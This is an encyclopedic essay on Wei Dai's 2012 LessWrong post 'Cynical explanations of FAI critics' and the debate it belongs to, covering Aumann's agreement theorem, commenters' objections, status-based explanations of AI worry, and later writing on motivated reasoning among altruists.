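# Wei Dai's "Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)" and the debate over motives in AI risk

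## What the 2012 post says, and what disagreement among critics shows

*Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* is a short post that Wei Dai published on the discussion site LessWrong on 13 August 2012. Many people had criticised one organisation's plan for making advanced AI safe, but few of them agreed on what to do instead. Wei Dai, one of the critics, suspected that faulty reasoning lay behind much of this and asked readers what they could usefully conclude. A cynical explanation attributes a belief to a bias, an interest or a wish for status rather than to the evidence. People on all sides of the AI debate have since offered such explanations of one another, but knowing why someone holds a belief does not establish whether it is true.

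Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better, using probability theory as their standard. Wei Dai, a regular contributor, is a computer engineer best known for b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash that the original Bitcoin paper cites. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI or SI), a research non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute planned to form a team to build "Friendly AI", or FAI, a very powerful AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity.

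Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarized the case for this plan in a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. By this argument, someone may create an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every way that matters, within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score. Humans will be too weak to stop it. The outcome then depends on whether the rule fits reasonably well with what humans want, since an AGI with the wrong rule would essentially wipe humanity out. Karnofsky thought the institute was making matters worse by encouraging work on AI agents when AI tools would be safer. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky was still asking whether MIRI should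 mainly think about building its own FAI or about producing research for everyone's use.

### The argument of the post

After links to two related posts, one of them the programmer Aaron Swartz's cynical explanation of people who worry about FAI and the other called "A belief propagation graph", Wei Dai listed seven things that critics had proposed instead of the institute's plan:

- work on computer security
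- better laws and institutions
- mind uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer
- intelligence amplification, which means making humans themselves more intelligent
- AI that does not act on its own, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, a "tool" AI, or software for automated formal reasoning
- mainstream academic work on AGI, or trust that the academics know what they are doing
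- more mundane goals, and no more worrying about the Singularity (the expected arrival of intelligence far above the human level)

Wei Dai next relied on a premise he took as familiar, that ideal reasoners do not disagree. If so, most of these proposals, and perhaps all, are probably due partly to irrationality in the people who make them.

Wei Dai then applied this approach to Wei Dai's own suggestion, which was intelligence amplification or uploading. Wei Dai noticed a habit behind it: great optimism about a technology at first, then growing pessimism as the details came in. This led to more confidence in technologies Wei Dai knew slightly than in those studied closely. The same thing had happened before with the Cypherpunks, a movement that hoped to protect privacy and change politics through cryptography. Wei Dai was an enthusiast and invented some of the key technology the programme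 needed, but gave up on it after seeing in more detail how it would have to work.

Wei Dai declined to explain the other critics, so as not to offend them, and said readers could easily come up with explanations of their own. Wei Dai concluded that no critic of FAI, Wei Dai included, deserved trust, and that Yudkowsky and colleagues were not much better at reasoning their way to the right answer. Wei Dai did not know what followed from this and asked LessWrong readers.

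Despite its title, the post doesn't attribute anyone's views to discreditable motives such as a wish for money, attention or status. The one bias Wei Dai described is overrating uploading because a person hasn't yet encountered its difficulties. This could happen to someone with no stake in uploading, so it is not motivated reasoning, in which what people want to be true steers them towards a conclusion.

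The self-diagnosis also has a narrower effect than the gloomy ending suggests. It gives Wei Dai a reason to rate uploading and intelligence amplification lower, but not to rate Friendly AI higher, because Wei Dai had studied Friendly AI at length and was more likely to have seen its difficulties already. Wei Dai claimed only that a judgement formed in this way lends little support to its conclusion. Uploading might still be the best of the seven ideas, so the argument does not commit the genetic fallacy, which is to treat the origin of a belief as proof that the belief is false.

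### Why ideal reasoners are not supposed to disagree

The premise comes from a theorem that LessWrong's members knew well, and LessWrong Wiki's *Aumann's agreement theorem* states it plainly. A prior is the probability that someone gives to an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

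"Common knowledge" is a demanding condition. Both people must know the two posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

In the proof, each way the world might be is a state. Each person's knowledge divides the states into cells, so that the person knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. Let P be the smallest set of states that contains the true state and is made up of whole cells for each of the two people. A fact is common knowledge if and only if it holds throughout P. If it is common knowledge that the first person gives the event A probability q₁, then A has probability q₁ in each of that person's cells inside P, so p(A ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P). If it is also common knowledge that the second person gives A probability q₂, then p(A ∩ P) = q₂ · p(P) by the same reasoning. Both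 people share the prior p, so q₁ = q₂.

Aumann illustrated it with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. An opinion can carry a lot of evidence in this way. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson called another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

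The summary can be ambiguous, though. If each person makes four tosses, and the first gets three heads and one tail while the second gets one head and three tails, the posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. Someone who hears "1/3" without knowing how many tosses the other had cannot tell whether it is based on one toss or four. The two may have to exchange revised numbers several times before they agree.

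It is also not enough for each person to know the other's probability. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and the second can tell only whether it is d. They consider the event "a or d", and the true state is a. The first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but they still disagree. This can happen because the second person doesn't know that the first knows the second's probability. As far as the second person knows, the state could be c, in which case the first could not rule out d and so would not know the second's probability.

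The theorem implies something like Wei Dai's premise. If two people disagree openly and go on disagreeing, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, though the theorem doesn't show which. Aumann knew that people who respect each other can disagree strongly about probabilities, and thought they might be ascribing systematic biases to one another. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him in conversation that people may also disregard information because it is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. Aumann's 1976 paper therefore includes motivated reasoning, though not under that name, as one possible reason why people fail to agree.

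But people can disagree for other reasons, which Wei Dai had already written about. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* (2009), Wei Dai worked through the proof and came to think the theorem was less relevant to practical life than it had seemed. Two people can reach common knowledge by sharing all their evidence, but then it is obvious without the theorem that they will agree. They can instead trade probabilities back and forth, but each must know exactly how the other's information is divided up and make long chains of deductions without error. Because the full exchange would take too long, two honest truth-seekers with the same prior may rationally disagree indefinitely. When a commenter cited work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which the parties need to exchange surprisingly little, Wei Dai answered that the computations would still be too hard for humans, most of whom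 cannot multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. In the same discussion, Wei Dai named three sources of disagreement among people who are trying to be rational: different priors, different computational shortcuts and errors, and incomplete exchange of information.

Only the second of these is a failure of reasoning in any ordinary sense. So by the 2009 analysis, Wei Dai inferred too quickly in 2012 from the critics' disagreement that they were less than rational, unless "less than rational" only means "not an ideal reasoner with unlimited time to talk".

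In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman later identified further assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. One is that the two people have common knowledge that each of them updates correctly on evidence. That can't be expected to hold among people who catalogue human bias. Because the proof needs this assumption, a suspicion of irrationality can be enough to sustain a disagreement, even if no one is irrational.

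### What the commenters objected to

Several commenters disputed the premise. One replied that reason does not supply people's values, so if one person values paper clips and another thumbtacks, both can be perfectly rational and still disagree about what to do. This objection matters here because Aumann's theorem is about the probabilities of events, while the critics were recommending courses of action. Two people could share every forecast about AI and still recommend different actions if one cared mostly about those alive today and the other about the distant future.

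Another commenter found the post condescending and wrote that agreement requires evidence people can share and priors that are close enough. The commenter thought the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of LessWrong essays, offered too little evidence for greatly superhuman AGI on reasonable hardware to overcome a difference in priors. Some of what people know is also hard to share. The Cypherpunk story is a fair example, though nobody in the thread used it. Wei Dai lost faith by building parts of the technology, and a reader who only hears about the loss of faith gets very little of what Wei Dai learned.

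The same commenter observed that the proposals do not exclude one another, since improving computer security does not stop anyone from improving laws. A second critic of the post went further and denied that there was any real disagreement. If someone tells a crowd that X is the largest member of a set, people who reply with larger members will name different ones, especially if X was a poor choice, without contradicting each other. On this view, the seven proposals are just seven examples of something better to do than build FAI.

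Wei Dai answered by naming particular critics and their views. Nick Szabo, another pioneer of digital money, thought that work on uploading was a waste of time and recommended computer security. Wei Dai thought that security was of little use and had promoted intelligence amplification. David Dalrymple, who had also criticised FAI, was working directly on uploading. Karnofsky presumably considered many academic AGI projects too risky because they aimed to build agents. Hanson had debated Yudkowsky at length over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, known as "foom", which was the subject of a 2013 book by the two of them. He expected the Singularity to be important and presumably would not want people to stop worrying about it.

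Those examples show that some critics did reject others' proposals outright, even allowing for the two cases in which Wei Dai was guessing. The commenter fell back on a different claim, that most critics would still rate the proposals they thought far-fetched as more achievable than FAI. Nobody in the thread had asked the critics whether they would. If the claim is true, however, most of them agreed that FAI was less achievable than the alternatives, which is what the institute most needed to know, and their disagreements about those alternatives don't change that.

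The commenter also said that Karnofsky was a biased sample of critics, because someone who did not take the institute's ideas seriously would never have written a detailed critique of them. The people who thought the whole subject pointless had mostly said nothing, so nobody could infer informed opinion in general from the views of those who spoke up.

### Ten thousand topics and three critics

The most exact objection used arithmetic. Suppose that one of 10,000 possible research topics is right, and that three remarkably good critics have each narrowed them to a shortlist of ten that is certain to contain it. Beyond that they have no skill, and each picks a favourite from their shortlist at random.

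Each list holds the right topic and nine others, so the three lists hold at most 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 topics, and at least 9,972 are on none of them. If an organisation has chosen a wrong topic, all three critics will almost certainly reject it. But the chance that all three put the right topic first is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000, and the chance that even two of them share a favourite is below 3%. Three excellent critics will therefore nearly always reject the same plan but recommend three different ones, which is roughly what Wei Dai had observed.

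This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that critics who disagree must be incompetent, but it is a weaker defence of the critics themselves. Suppose three other critics know nothing and choose their lists of ten at random. At least 9,970 topics will still be on none of their lists, and they will name three different favourites about 99.97% of the time, against about 97% for the excellent trio. An onlooker who sees only the pattern of rejections and favourites can hardly tell the two groups apart. The excellent critics are right to reject a wrong plan because the example stipulates that the right topic is on their lists. Wei Dai doubted that real critics have anything like that ability. To find out whether they do, one would have to look at their arguments or their past record.

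### Why averaging does not rescue the answer

Wei Dai replied that the post was never meant to vindicate FAI. Wei Dai worried that people's answers to the question "How should we face the Singularity?" were so noisy as to be close to useless, and wanted to know whether anyone could extract something from them. Spreading money over the most popular approaches would not work, because people disagreed even about whether a given approach was better than nothing, worse than nothing or of no consequence. Averaging everybody's answers would not work either, because much of the noise probably came from biases that many people share, which averaging does not cancel.

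Suppose, for example, that 100 people estimate the value of a project. Each answer contains an independent random error of typical size 10 and a bias of 5 in the same direction for everyone. Averaging the answers divides the typical random error by the square root of the number of people, from 10 to 10/√100 = 1, but leaves the bias at 5. With 10,000 people, the random error falls to 0.1 and the bias is still 5.

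Averaging still reduces the typical total error from about 11 for one person to about 5 for the crowd, so "close to useless" is too harsh for a case like this one. But the shared bias can mislead the crowd when the true value is near zero. If a project is really worth +2 and the bias lowers everyone's estimate by 5, the crowd's average will be near −3, give or take 1. The crowd will be fairly sure that a useful project does harm, and adding more people will make it surer.

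Wei Dai expected that trying to estimate the bias and subtract it would also fail, because whoever made the estimate would probably be heavily biased too, relative to how faint the true signal was. This seems to be a reason, beyond tact, for not diagnosing the other critics. If Wei Dai had explained away each rival proposal, the explanations would have come from someone with a competing proposal.

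Some commenters looked for a way forward that did not require anyone to be unbiased. One critic of FAI was glad that others were working on it, since the criticism might be wrong, and wanted LessWrong to act as a clearinghouse for parallel ideas. Another wanted the institute to study the risks first and let a separate organisation build AI, arguing that nobody should judge the safety of their own product. A third took the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out. The institute had no roadmap with dates and milestones, and this commenter thought the vagueness matched the pattern of many failed undertakings. Someone replied that it also matched the fundamental research that eventually led to thermodynamics and the transistor.

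## Explanations offered in 2012 for people who worry about AI

The only bias Wei Dai had explained was Wei Dai's own. Other LessWrong users were more willing to explain strangers' motives, and in 2012 several tried to say why so many members of a site about good reasoning cared so much about Friendly AI.

### Aaron Swartz's explanation

In *A cynical explanation for why rationalists worry about FAI* (2012), Aaron Swartz, posting as aaronsw, recalled telling a friend stories about LessWrong. The friend asked whether people there shared an interest in FAI just by coincidence, and whether they would all be working on asteroids if Yudkowsky had been obsessed with asteroids.

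Swartz allowed that rationality might simply compel people to focus on FAI, but he thought it had a special attraction for "armchair rationalists" because it let them be heroes without confronting reality. He argued that saving the planet from an asteroid would require building things, testing them and solving a lot of engineering problems, while saving it from AI could be done entirely from bed. Many AI researchers did build models and analyse data, but according to Swartz the institute's supporters called this dangerous and wanted nobody to start until they had solved all the theoretical problems perfectly. He conceded that none of this proved that work on FAI was irrational, but he found it suspicious that people who liked thinking about ideas had persuaded themselves that they could save the species by doing so.

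Commenters protested that the work was hard. One challenged Swartz to show how an AI could use Löb's theorem to prove that a change to itself would not cause a breakdown. Löb's theorem is a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. The challenge is a fair answer to the suggestion that FAI is easy, but it does little to address the rest of Swartz's complaint, since a person can work on a problem in mathematical logic in bed.

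A better objection was that Swartz had not taken an outside view. For asteroids, that means counting past impacts large enough to cause mass extinctions, which are very rare. Swartz had no comparable set of cases for AI, only a suspicion about the sort of people who worried about it. Difficulty is also a reason to avoid a project, other things being equal, so people who preferred AI to asteroids might have been choosing sensibly.

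Swartz's answer doesn't fit his friend's question very well either. The friend suspected that LessWrong's members would have followed Yudkowsky to any cause. If that is right, they would have followed him to asteroids too, despite the engineering required, so the comfort of armchair work wouldn't explain their interest in AI.

### Status within LessWrong

Some commenters preferred an explanation based on status, which Wei Dai would later take much further. One suggested that people show their good character by worrying publicly about moral issues, and that more far-fetched worries work better. Someone answered that concern for puppies or soup kitchens would win far more respect from neighbours and colleagues than concern about a robot apocalypse. The reply was that people evolved in groups of about a hundred at most and will work absurdly hard to rise in a small group, whatever outsiders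 think, and that on LessWrong the way to rise was to worry about AI.

Another commenter pointed out that this argument works for any topic, since people can impress those who care about something by worrying about it too. Alumni can impress one another by fretting about the college sports team, and chemists can do it by caring about chemistry. The argument applies to true beliefs as well as false ones, and it doesn't explain why LessWrong had settled on AI. The best guess anyone offered was that it began with Yudkowsky, who worried about AI and had the highest status on the site. Once other respected members worried too, newcomers could join a high-status group by agreeing with it. This would explain why the site focused on AI, but only by returning to the friend's suspicion that the topic was an accident of the founder's interests.

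One member reported the opposite order of events, saying they would never have listened to Yudkowsky if he had not been talking about AI. If most members were like this, the site had gathered people who already cared about the subject, and there was little conformity to explain. The same member acknowledged that others might have come through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and apparently many did. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, wrote in a 2013 comment on Wei Dai's *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012) that he often asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI and come to care about its work, and that the most common answer was the Harry Potter story. This fits the friend's theory better than Swartz's, though we would also expect it if the story led people to good arguments about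 AI.

Commenters soon questioned Swartz's own motives. In another post from the same period, written as aaronsw, he used the institute's list of frequently asked questions as an example of too little self-scepticism. One commenter said that Swartz had set out to associate the institute with self-delusion and had then disguised this as a general point about rationality. A second imagined someone who thought the Singularity was nonsense but was honest enough to read the institute's website and ask what he was missing. Swartz said he would love to have a less provocative example, and later put one in. Months afterwards, a third commenter argued that the accusation had been wrong. The accuser did not accept this, so the commenters still disagreed about Swartz's intentions even though they had been able to ask him.

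### Short and long routes to a belief

A LessWrong member called Dmytry offered a more general explanation in the belief propagation graph that Wei Dai had linked to, a diagram of the routes by which people might come to believe that AI is dangerous. The routes differ in "latency", a term Dmytry borrowed from electrical engineering for the delay before a signal gets through. In the diagram, biases affect the belief almost at once, rules of thumb for classifying beliefs take slightly longer, and imagining the AI as a kind of person takes longer still. A valid estimate has to get past a series of complicated obstacles, many of them unknown, and Dmytry thought this would take nearly as long as writing the AI itself. Until someone has done that work, their belief depends on whatever biases they have failed to remove.

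Dmytry compared this to predicting the income from new software in far less time than it takes to write it. Nobody can do the full calculation, so a sensible person looks at similar projects. Removing one's biases is no substitute for the calculation, just as a student with no prejudices about a maths problem still has to do the homework.

Wei Dai wanted the general theory first, with simpler examples, and another commenter still had no idea what the model was. The diagram also didn't show how large the biases were, and some of its short routes lead to disbelief. Dmytry agreed that fiction can push people toward belief or disbelief. Someone who dismisses dangerous AI because it sounds like a film has not done the work needed for a valid estimate either. If a valid estimate really is so hard to reach, people should hold weak opinions about AI risk in both directions, and a weak opinion about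 a possible catastrophe can still justify a good deal of caution. By the diagram's standard, Dmytry also took a short route in later suggesting that a superintelligent AI might spare humanity in case its makers were testing it in a simulated world, and admitted that this was not very rigorous.

Wei Dai told Dmytry that none of the listed biases, except perhaps fiction, applied to Wei Dai, who still worried a lot about unfriendly AI. A commenter did not believe this, saying that all humans have the standard biases and commonly notice them in everyone but themselves. Wei Dai asked which biases the commenter meant. The commenter replied that nobody should have to prove that Wei Dai's mind worked like other people's, and Wei Dai agreed to give reasons.

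Another commenter asked whether Wei Dai would still worry about AI if neither the institute nor LessWrong existed. Wei Dai could point to a post from 1997, before either existed. In it, Wei Dai had written that there was a "very realistic chance" that the Singularity would be undesirable to many people, and that perhaps the only entity to emerge from it would have the personality of the Blight, the murderous superintelligence in Vernor Vinge's 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

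LessWrong opened twelve years after that post, so neither the site's influence nor a wish to impress its members can have started Wei Dai's worry. Either may still have sustained that worry, or turned a general fear of a bad Singularity into a specific concern with Friendly AI. This argument doesn't apply to members who arrived in 2010 with no earlier interest in the subject.

The 1997 post also leaves open the influence of fiction, since it described the danger by naming a character from a novel. Wei Dai volunteered that Vinge's novels had been a strong influence, and hoped that the same ideas in a dry academic paper would have had a similar effect, but could not think how to check. Dmytry complained that fiction writers choose a sudden AI catastrophe from a huge number of possible plots because it makes a good story. That is a reason to give no weight to the idea's familiarity alone. But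 Vinge was also a professor of computer science, and a novel can introduce readers to a serious possibility.

### Biases in the people who would build it

Wei Dai's "sane enough" post used biases to predict what might go wrong in a project that did not yet exist. Even if building FAI looked likely to increase the risk, that estimate might be wrong, so there was a case for investigating seriously before giving up. But Wei Dai worried that the investigation itself could be dangerous if the investigators were not fully rational. They might be overconfident and overrate the plan's safety, refuse to write off a lot of theory they had already produced (the sunk cost fallacy), or become too attached to their status and identity as FAI researchers. If the team decided to stop, some members might leave and start their own AI projects, taking dangerous knowledge with them.

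This is a much better use of a cynical explanation than Swartz's. The dangers are common enough to plan for in any team, so nobody has to establish what a particular person secretly wants.

Commenters proposed several checks. One was to have separate people judge whether the project was feasible, so that nobody's job depended on the answer. Another was to copy a NASA software group whose testers had a half-hostile relationship with its programmers. Wei Dai pointed to public cryptography, in which dozens of teams submit rival designs and attack one another's, but doubted that an FAI organisation would have enough people or money. Someone else suggested two teams, one assigned to prove a design feasible and the other to prove it infeasible.

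Publishers use a similar method with proofreaders, and a commenter explained why it works. Suppose one proofreader finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 12 errors on both lists (the numbers are invented). The second has caught 12 of the first one's 20 errors, or 60%. If the second also catches 60% of all errors, the text has 15/0.6 = 25. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so about two remain. The estimate assumes that the proofreaders miss errors independently. If there are ten more errors of a kind that both always miss, the calculation still gives two. A reply cited a 1997 paper by Hatton on software as a warning that separate teams' mistakes are not independent. Two FAI teams who had learned the subject from the same essays would probably miss some of the same errors.

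Muehlhauser replied that he had nothing special to say on the question. He thought the suggestions reasonable and expected more to turn up, since MIRI was still years from recruiting an FAI team. He asked whether the problem mattered for anything MIRI had to decide soon. Wei Dai thought it did, because every suggested safeguard would multiply the cost and slow down careful builders, while people who did not care about safety continued at full speed. That made FAI work less likely to succeed in time to justify the harm it might do by bringing AI closer.

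Muehlhauser had always assumed that FAI would be extremely hard and was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should ever build it. He valued the research partly for what it would teach them about strategy, though he admitted it had taught them very little so far. He also doubted that even Yudkowsky would keep going if evidence mounted that the outcome would be bad. Wei Dai was less sure that Yudkowsky would stop, but he worried more about the outsiders MIRI's papers would attract. He asked how MIRI would get everyone else to stop if it one day concluded that the work was too dangerous.

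### The outside view in 2013

By August 2013 Wei Dai had an argument that did not rely on anyone's psychology. Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, had said that a good FAI team would demand very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Wei Dai asked how a team could meet those standards. An FAI design would contain many philosophical assumptions, some of which might govern the world forever, yet philosophers had fully solved almost no important problems. Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for problems that resembled one another, where optimism was rampant and unforeseen trouble was common, and Wei Dai thought the philosophical problems in FAI design fit that description.

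A commenter objected that the record was unfair to philosophy, because once people solve a philosophical problem they usually start calling it science. Wei Dai answered that people could check the solutions to most of those problems by proof or experiment, but that this did not seem true of the problems in FAI.

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He thought philosophers who argued about free will were "entirely different sorts of creatures", with methods he would never consider using. He would be nervous only if someone who thought as he did, such as the writer Gary Drescher, had spent decades on one of the remaining problems and failed. Wei Dai asked whether the inventors of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory belonged in Yudkowsky's class, since they had missed problems that others later found in their ideas. Wei Dai was afraid that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong while believing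 they were right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether anyone had to solve these problems first, since people might build AI that left humans in control and able to go on thinking. Wei Dai replied that less careful people would not wait for the methods needed to keep control.

A track record has an advantage over a diagnosis of motive because it includes failures from every cause, so nobody has to say whether vanity or difficulty was responsible. But someone has to choose which cases to count, and people can choose in their own favour. Yudkowsky excluded nearly everyone who had tried and failed, which left him almost no record to learn from.

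### What a motive does to testimony

Yudkowsky had set out the logical problem with all such explanations in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). The original cause of a belief is different from the evidence people now have for it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since confirmed it so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Where the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky thought people should consider the source and distrust someone with a bad motive who offers only their own authority. But he thought they should address any technical arguments first, and not expect to settle a technical question by psychoanalysing the people involved.

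A motive also rarely shows that a belief is false. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement imagined a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not make the position wrong. Wishful thinking produces true beliefs as well as false ones, so learning that a belief came from wishful thinking removes a reason to accept the belief but gives no reason to reject it. Klement explained that a belief's origin gives a reason to reject it only if the process that produced it gives false answers much more often than true ones, as when a teenager is determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

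An invented example shows how much difference a motive can make. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain AI project is dangerous, and then an expert says that it is. The expert would say this with a probability of 90% if it were true and 30% if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the reader should now believe it with a probability of

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

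The reader then learns that the expert's friends admire people who give such warnings, so that the two probabilities are really 95% and 85%. The answer becomes

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.85) = 0.19 / 0.87 ≈ 22%.

The expert's warning now provides almost no evidence, so the reader's estimate returns to about 20%. It would fall well below 20% only if the expert were more likely to give the warning when it was false than when it was true. If those probabilities were 60% and 40%, the estimate would be 14%.

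If Swartz was right about armchair rationalists, outsiders should have given little weight to how many LessWrong members worried about AI. Swartz being right would not have made the members' arguments any better or worse, but outsiders could not examine all of those arguments. Muehlhauser said that strategy meetings at MIRI quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. Anyone outside those meetings had to take the conclusions on trust, and so had good reason to care about motives.

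Readers may need to discount even written arguments. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post described a company scientist who tests a new drug. The company mainly fears one particular side effect, and the scientist shows, honestly and carefully, that the drug does not cause it. Because nearly all the effort went into that question, nobody looks for a different side effect that the drug does cause. A reader could check every step of the study and find nothing wrong.

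## Wei Dai's later explanations from status, and Richard Ngo's reply

People who give away their time and money can have a stake in a conclusion, just as a drug company's scientist can. Jonah Sinick, a former research analyst at GiveWell, made this point on LessWrong in 2013 about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to identify and support the projects that do the most good. Sinick argued that once people measure the good they do, the total becomes a source of status, much as income is elsewhere, and this gives them a motive to overvalue the work they are good at and undervalue other people's.

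Sinick gave no examples and asked commenters not to give any, for fear of setting the movement's factions against each other. One commenter found the question hard to think about without examples. Another linked Wei Dai's 2012 post as an earlier discussion of the issue, then decided that it was about a different issue, though perhaps a related one. The correction was fair, because the bias Wei Dai had admitted did not depend on having a stake in uploading, while Sinick's altruists do have something to gain.

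Sinick may have done the same. A commenter pointed out that Sinick had recently been trying to persuade Yudkowsky to spend less time on FAI research and more on spreading ideas, and had now published an explanation of why altruists overrate the work they have chosen. The commenter thought the explanation almost certainly true and didn't suspect Sinick of anything crude, but said that readers take a post about bias differently when it comes just after an argument. The commenter suggested keeping such posts in draft for a couple of weeks or mentioning the argument openly. Another commenter preferred openness and tried it immediately, admitting that power struggles made them anxious and that they had been making the discussion more abstract to avoid one. They then noticed that working this out had taken much of the effort of writing the comment.

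The timing is a reason to be careful about applying Sinick's point to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't weaken the general point, which applies equally to Sinick's preference for outreach.

### Looking for a slant in the errors

In 2021 Linch Zhang, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, did give examples, beginning with a consultant who had once estimated the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company developing it. Rereading the work a decade later, the consultant saw that almost every choice had leaned slightly in the device's favour. Each was reasonable, and the reviewers had noticed nothing. Small biases like these compound, so an estimate that multiplies ten numbers, each 10% too high, comes out at about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) the correct value.

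Zhang reasoned that honest mistakes should err in both directions, while motivated ones should favour the conclusion an organisation wants, so closer reviews should usually lower its estimates. Some cases fitted this prediction. The errors a critic found in Animal Charity Evaluators' work in 2018 mostly made charities look better. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had counted people who changed their plans because of its advice, but some of them gave it much less credit when a researcher asked them in detail.

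Zhang called the argument half-baked and said it addressed how likely such evidence would be if motivated reasoning were common, not how likely motivated reasoning is given the evidence. When a critic said that Zhang's cases were a biased selection, Zhang agreed, and concluded only that the movement had some motivated reasoning and that it might be common. Finding out whether it is common would require reviewing all of the movement's impact assessments, or a representative sample.

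Even a consistent slant could have an innocent cause. If ten equally good charities make honest but noisy estimates of their own value, the one with the highest figure will get the most attention, and a second look will usually lower that figure. Zhang described a similar effect on who joins a field. A friend in cryptocurrency trading had noticed that most new crypto companies made sense only if bitcoin rose at least fivefold, so they attracted people who expected that. In the same way, an organisation working on AI risk would mostly attract people who think the risk is high, even if none of them cared about status.

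Zhang wanted the movement to pay outsiders to assess its organisations, and wanted the organisations to reward staff who criticised their work. Zhang also hoped that newcomers would learn scepticism early, but distrusted appeals to individual virtue as the main solution to an institutional problem. Zhang left Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, off the list of organisations to assess because so many people depended on its money that Zhang did not think an independent assessment was realistic.

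### Credit before the results are in

In 2012, Wei Dai worried that an FAI team might grow too attached to its status to stop. About a decade later, he extended this worry to altruists in general in *Managing risks while trying to do good*. He was interested in this partly because of his family's history, and he thought people trying to do good had caused more harm than one would naively expect. He attributed some of this harm to corruption by power and to people who use altruism as an excuse to seek power. But he thought sincere altruists were also at risk, because almost everyone wants status and others often award it for trying to do good, before the consequences are known.

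Suppose a project has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so on average it does more harm than good. If its founder leaves out the danger, supporters see a project worth 10. The founder gets the credit at once, and nine times out of ten the harm never happens. A founder who describes the danger fully has to admit that the project isn't worth doing. Wei Dai thought that people in this position would play down the risk when talking to others, and perhaps in their own thinking, so this can happen without anyone lying.

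He did not think the custom could simply end, since early credit motivates people and gives them the influence they need. Individuals could make a habit of asking which risks they were overlooking. Organisations could appoint risk managers, and the movement could appoint others to work across organisations. Everyone could give more credit to people who took risks seriously and less to those who did not. Wei Dai warned that this last remedy might only produce "risk management theaters", displays of caution that outsiders know too little to see through. He suggested watching for obvious failures, such as having no up-to-date list of important risks or dodging questions about them.

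Wei Dai then found it hard to apply even that test. He wrote down an example of someone dodging a question, but deleted it because the person was probably already pressing their organisation to take risk more seriously and he didn't want to damage the relationship. A commenter described a similar problem, saying that so few people ask the public to criticise their own projects that readers take the request as a sign of unusual danger, and that most who try it regret it. Another commenter, who had worked on recruiting people to the movement, said that recruiters who developed doubts tended to leave and that more enthusiastic people replaced them.

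Wei Dai listed the risks in his own work, which he described as thinking and writing about important, neglected ideas:

- He might be wrong or overconfident, and mislead people.
- Readers might take a good idea too far.
- An idea might help people build more capable AI faster than it helped them make AI safe.
- By raising an idea first and then not pursuing it hard, he might delay progress that someone else would have made.
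- He might say something that damaged his reputation and harmed people or causes connected with him.

He had a precaution for most of these, such as following later discussions and arguing with people who took his ideas too seriously, but none so far for the fourth. A commenter added the unilateralist's curse, in which one person publishes a dangerous idea after 20 others have considered it and kept quiet. If each of the 21 has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking the idea safe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%, even if none of them is seeking status.

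Wei Dai named no cases of harm, saying that readers could probably think of recent ones. His mechanism is plausible, but he gave no evidence of how often it operates. Altruists may also neglect risks because they are sure their work is good and want to get on with it. A risk officer would help in either case, so appointing one is worthwhile even if the explanation from status is wrong.

### What success does to curiosity

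Status might also affect people who already have plenty of it. In *High Status and Stupidity* (2010), Yudkowsky asked why intelligent conversation seemed so much harder with eminent people than with the smart graduate students they used to be. One hypothesis, which he credited to Michael Vassar, was that eminent people lose more face by changing their minds. Another was that the risk of taking up a new idea is worthwhile for people still gaining status but not for those who already have it.

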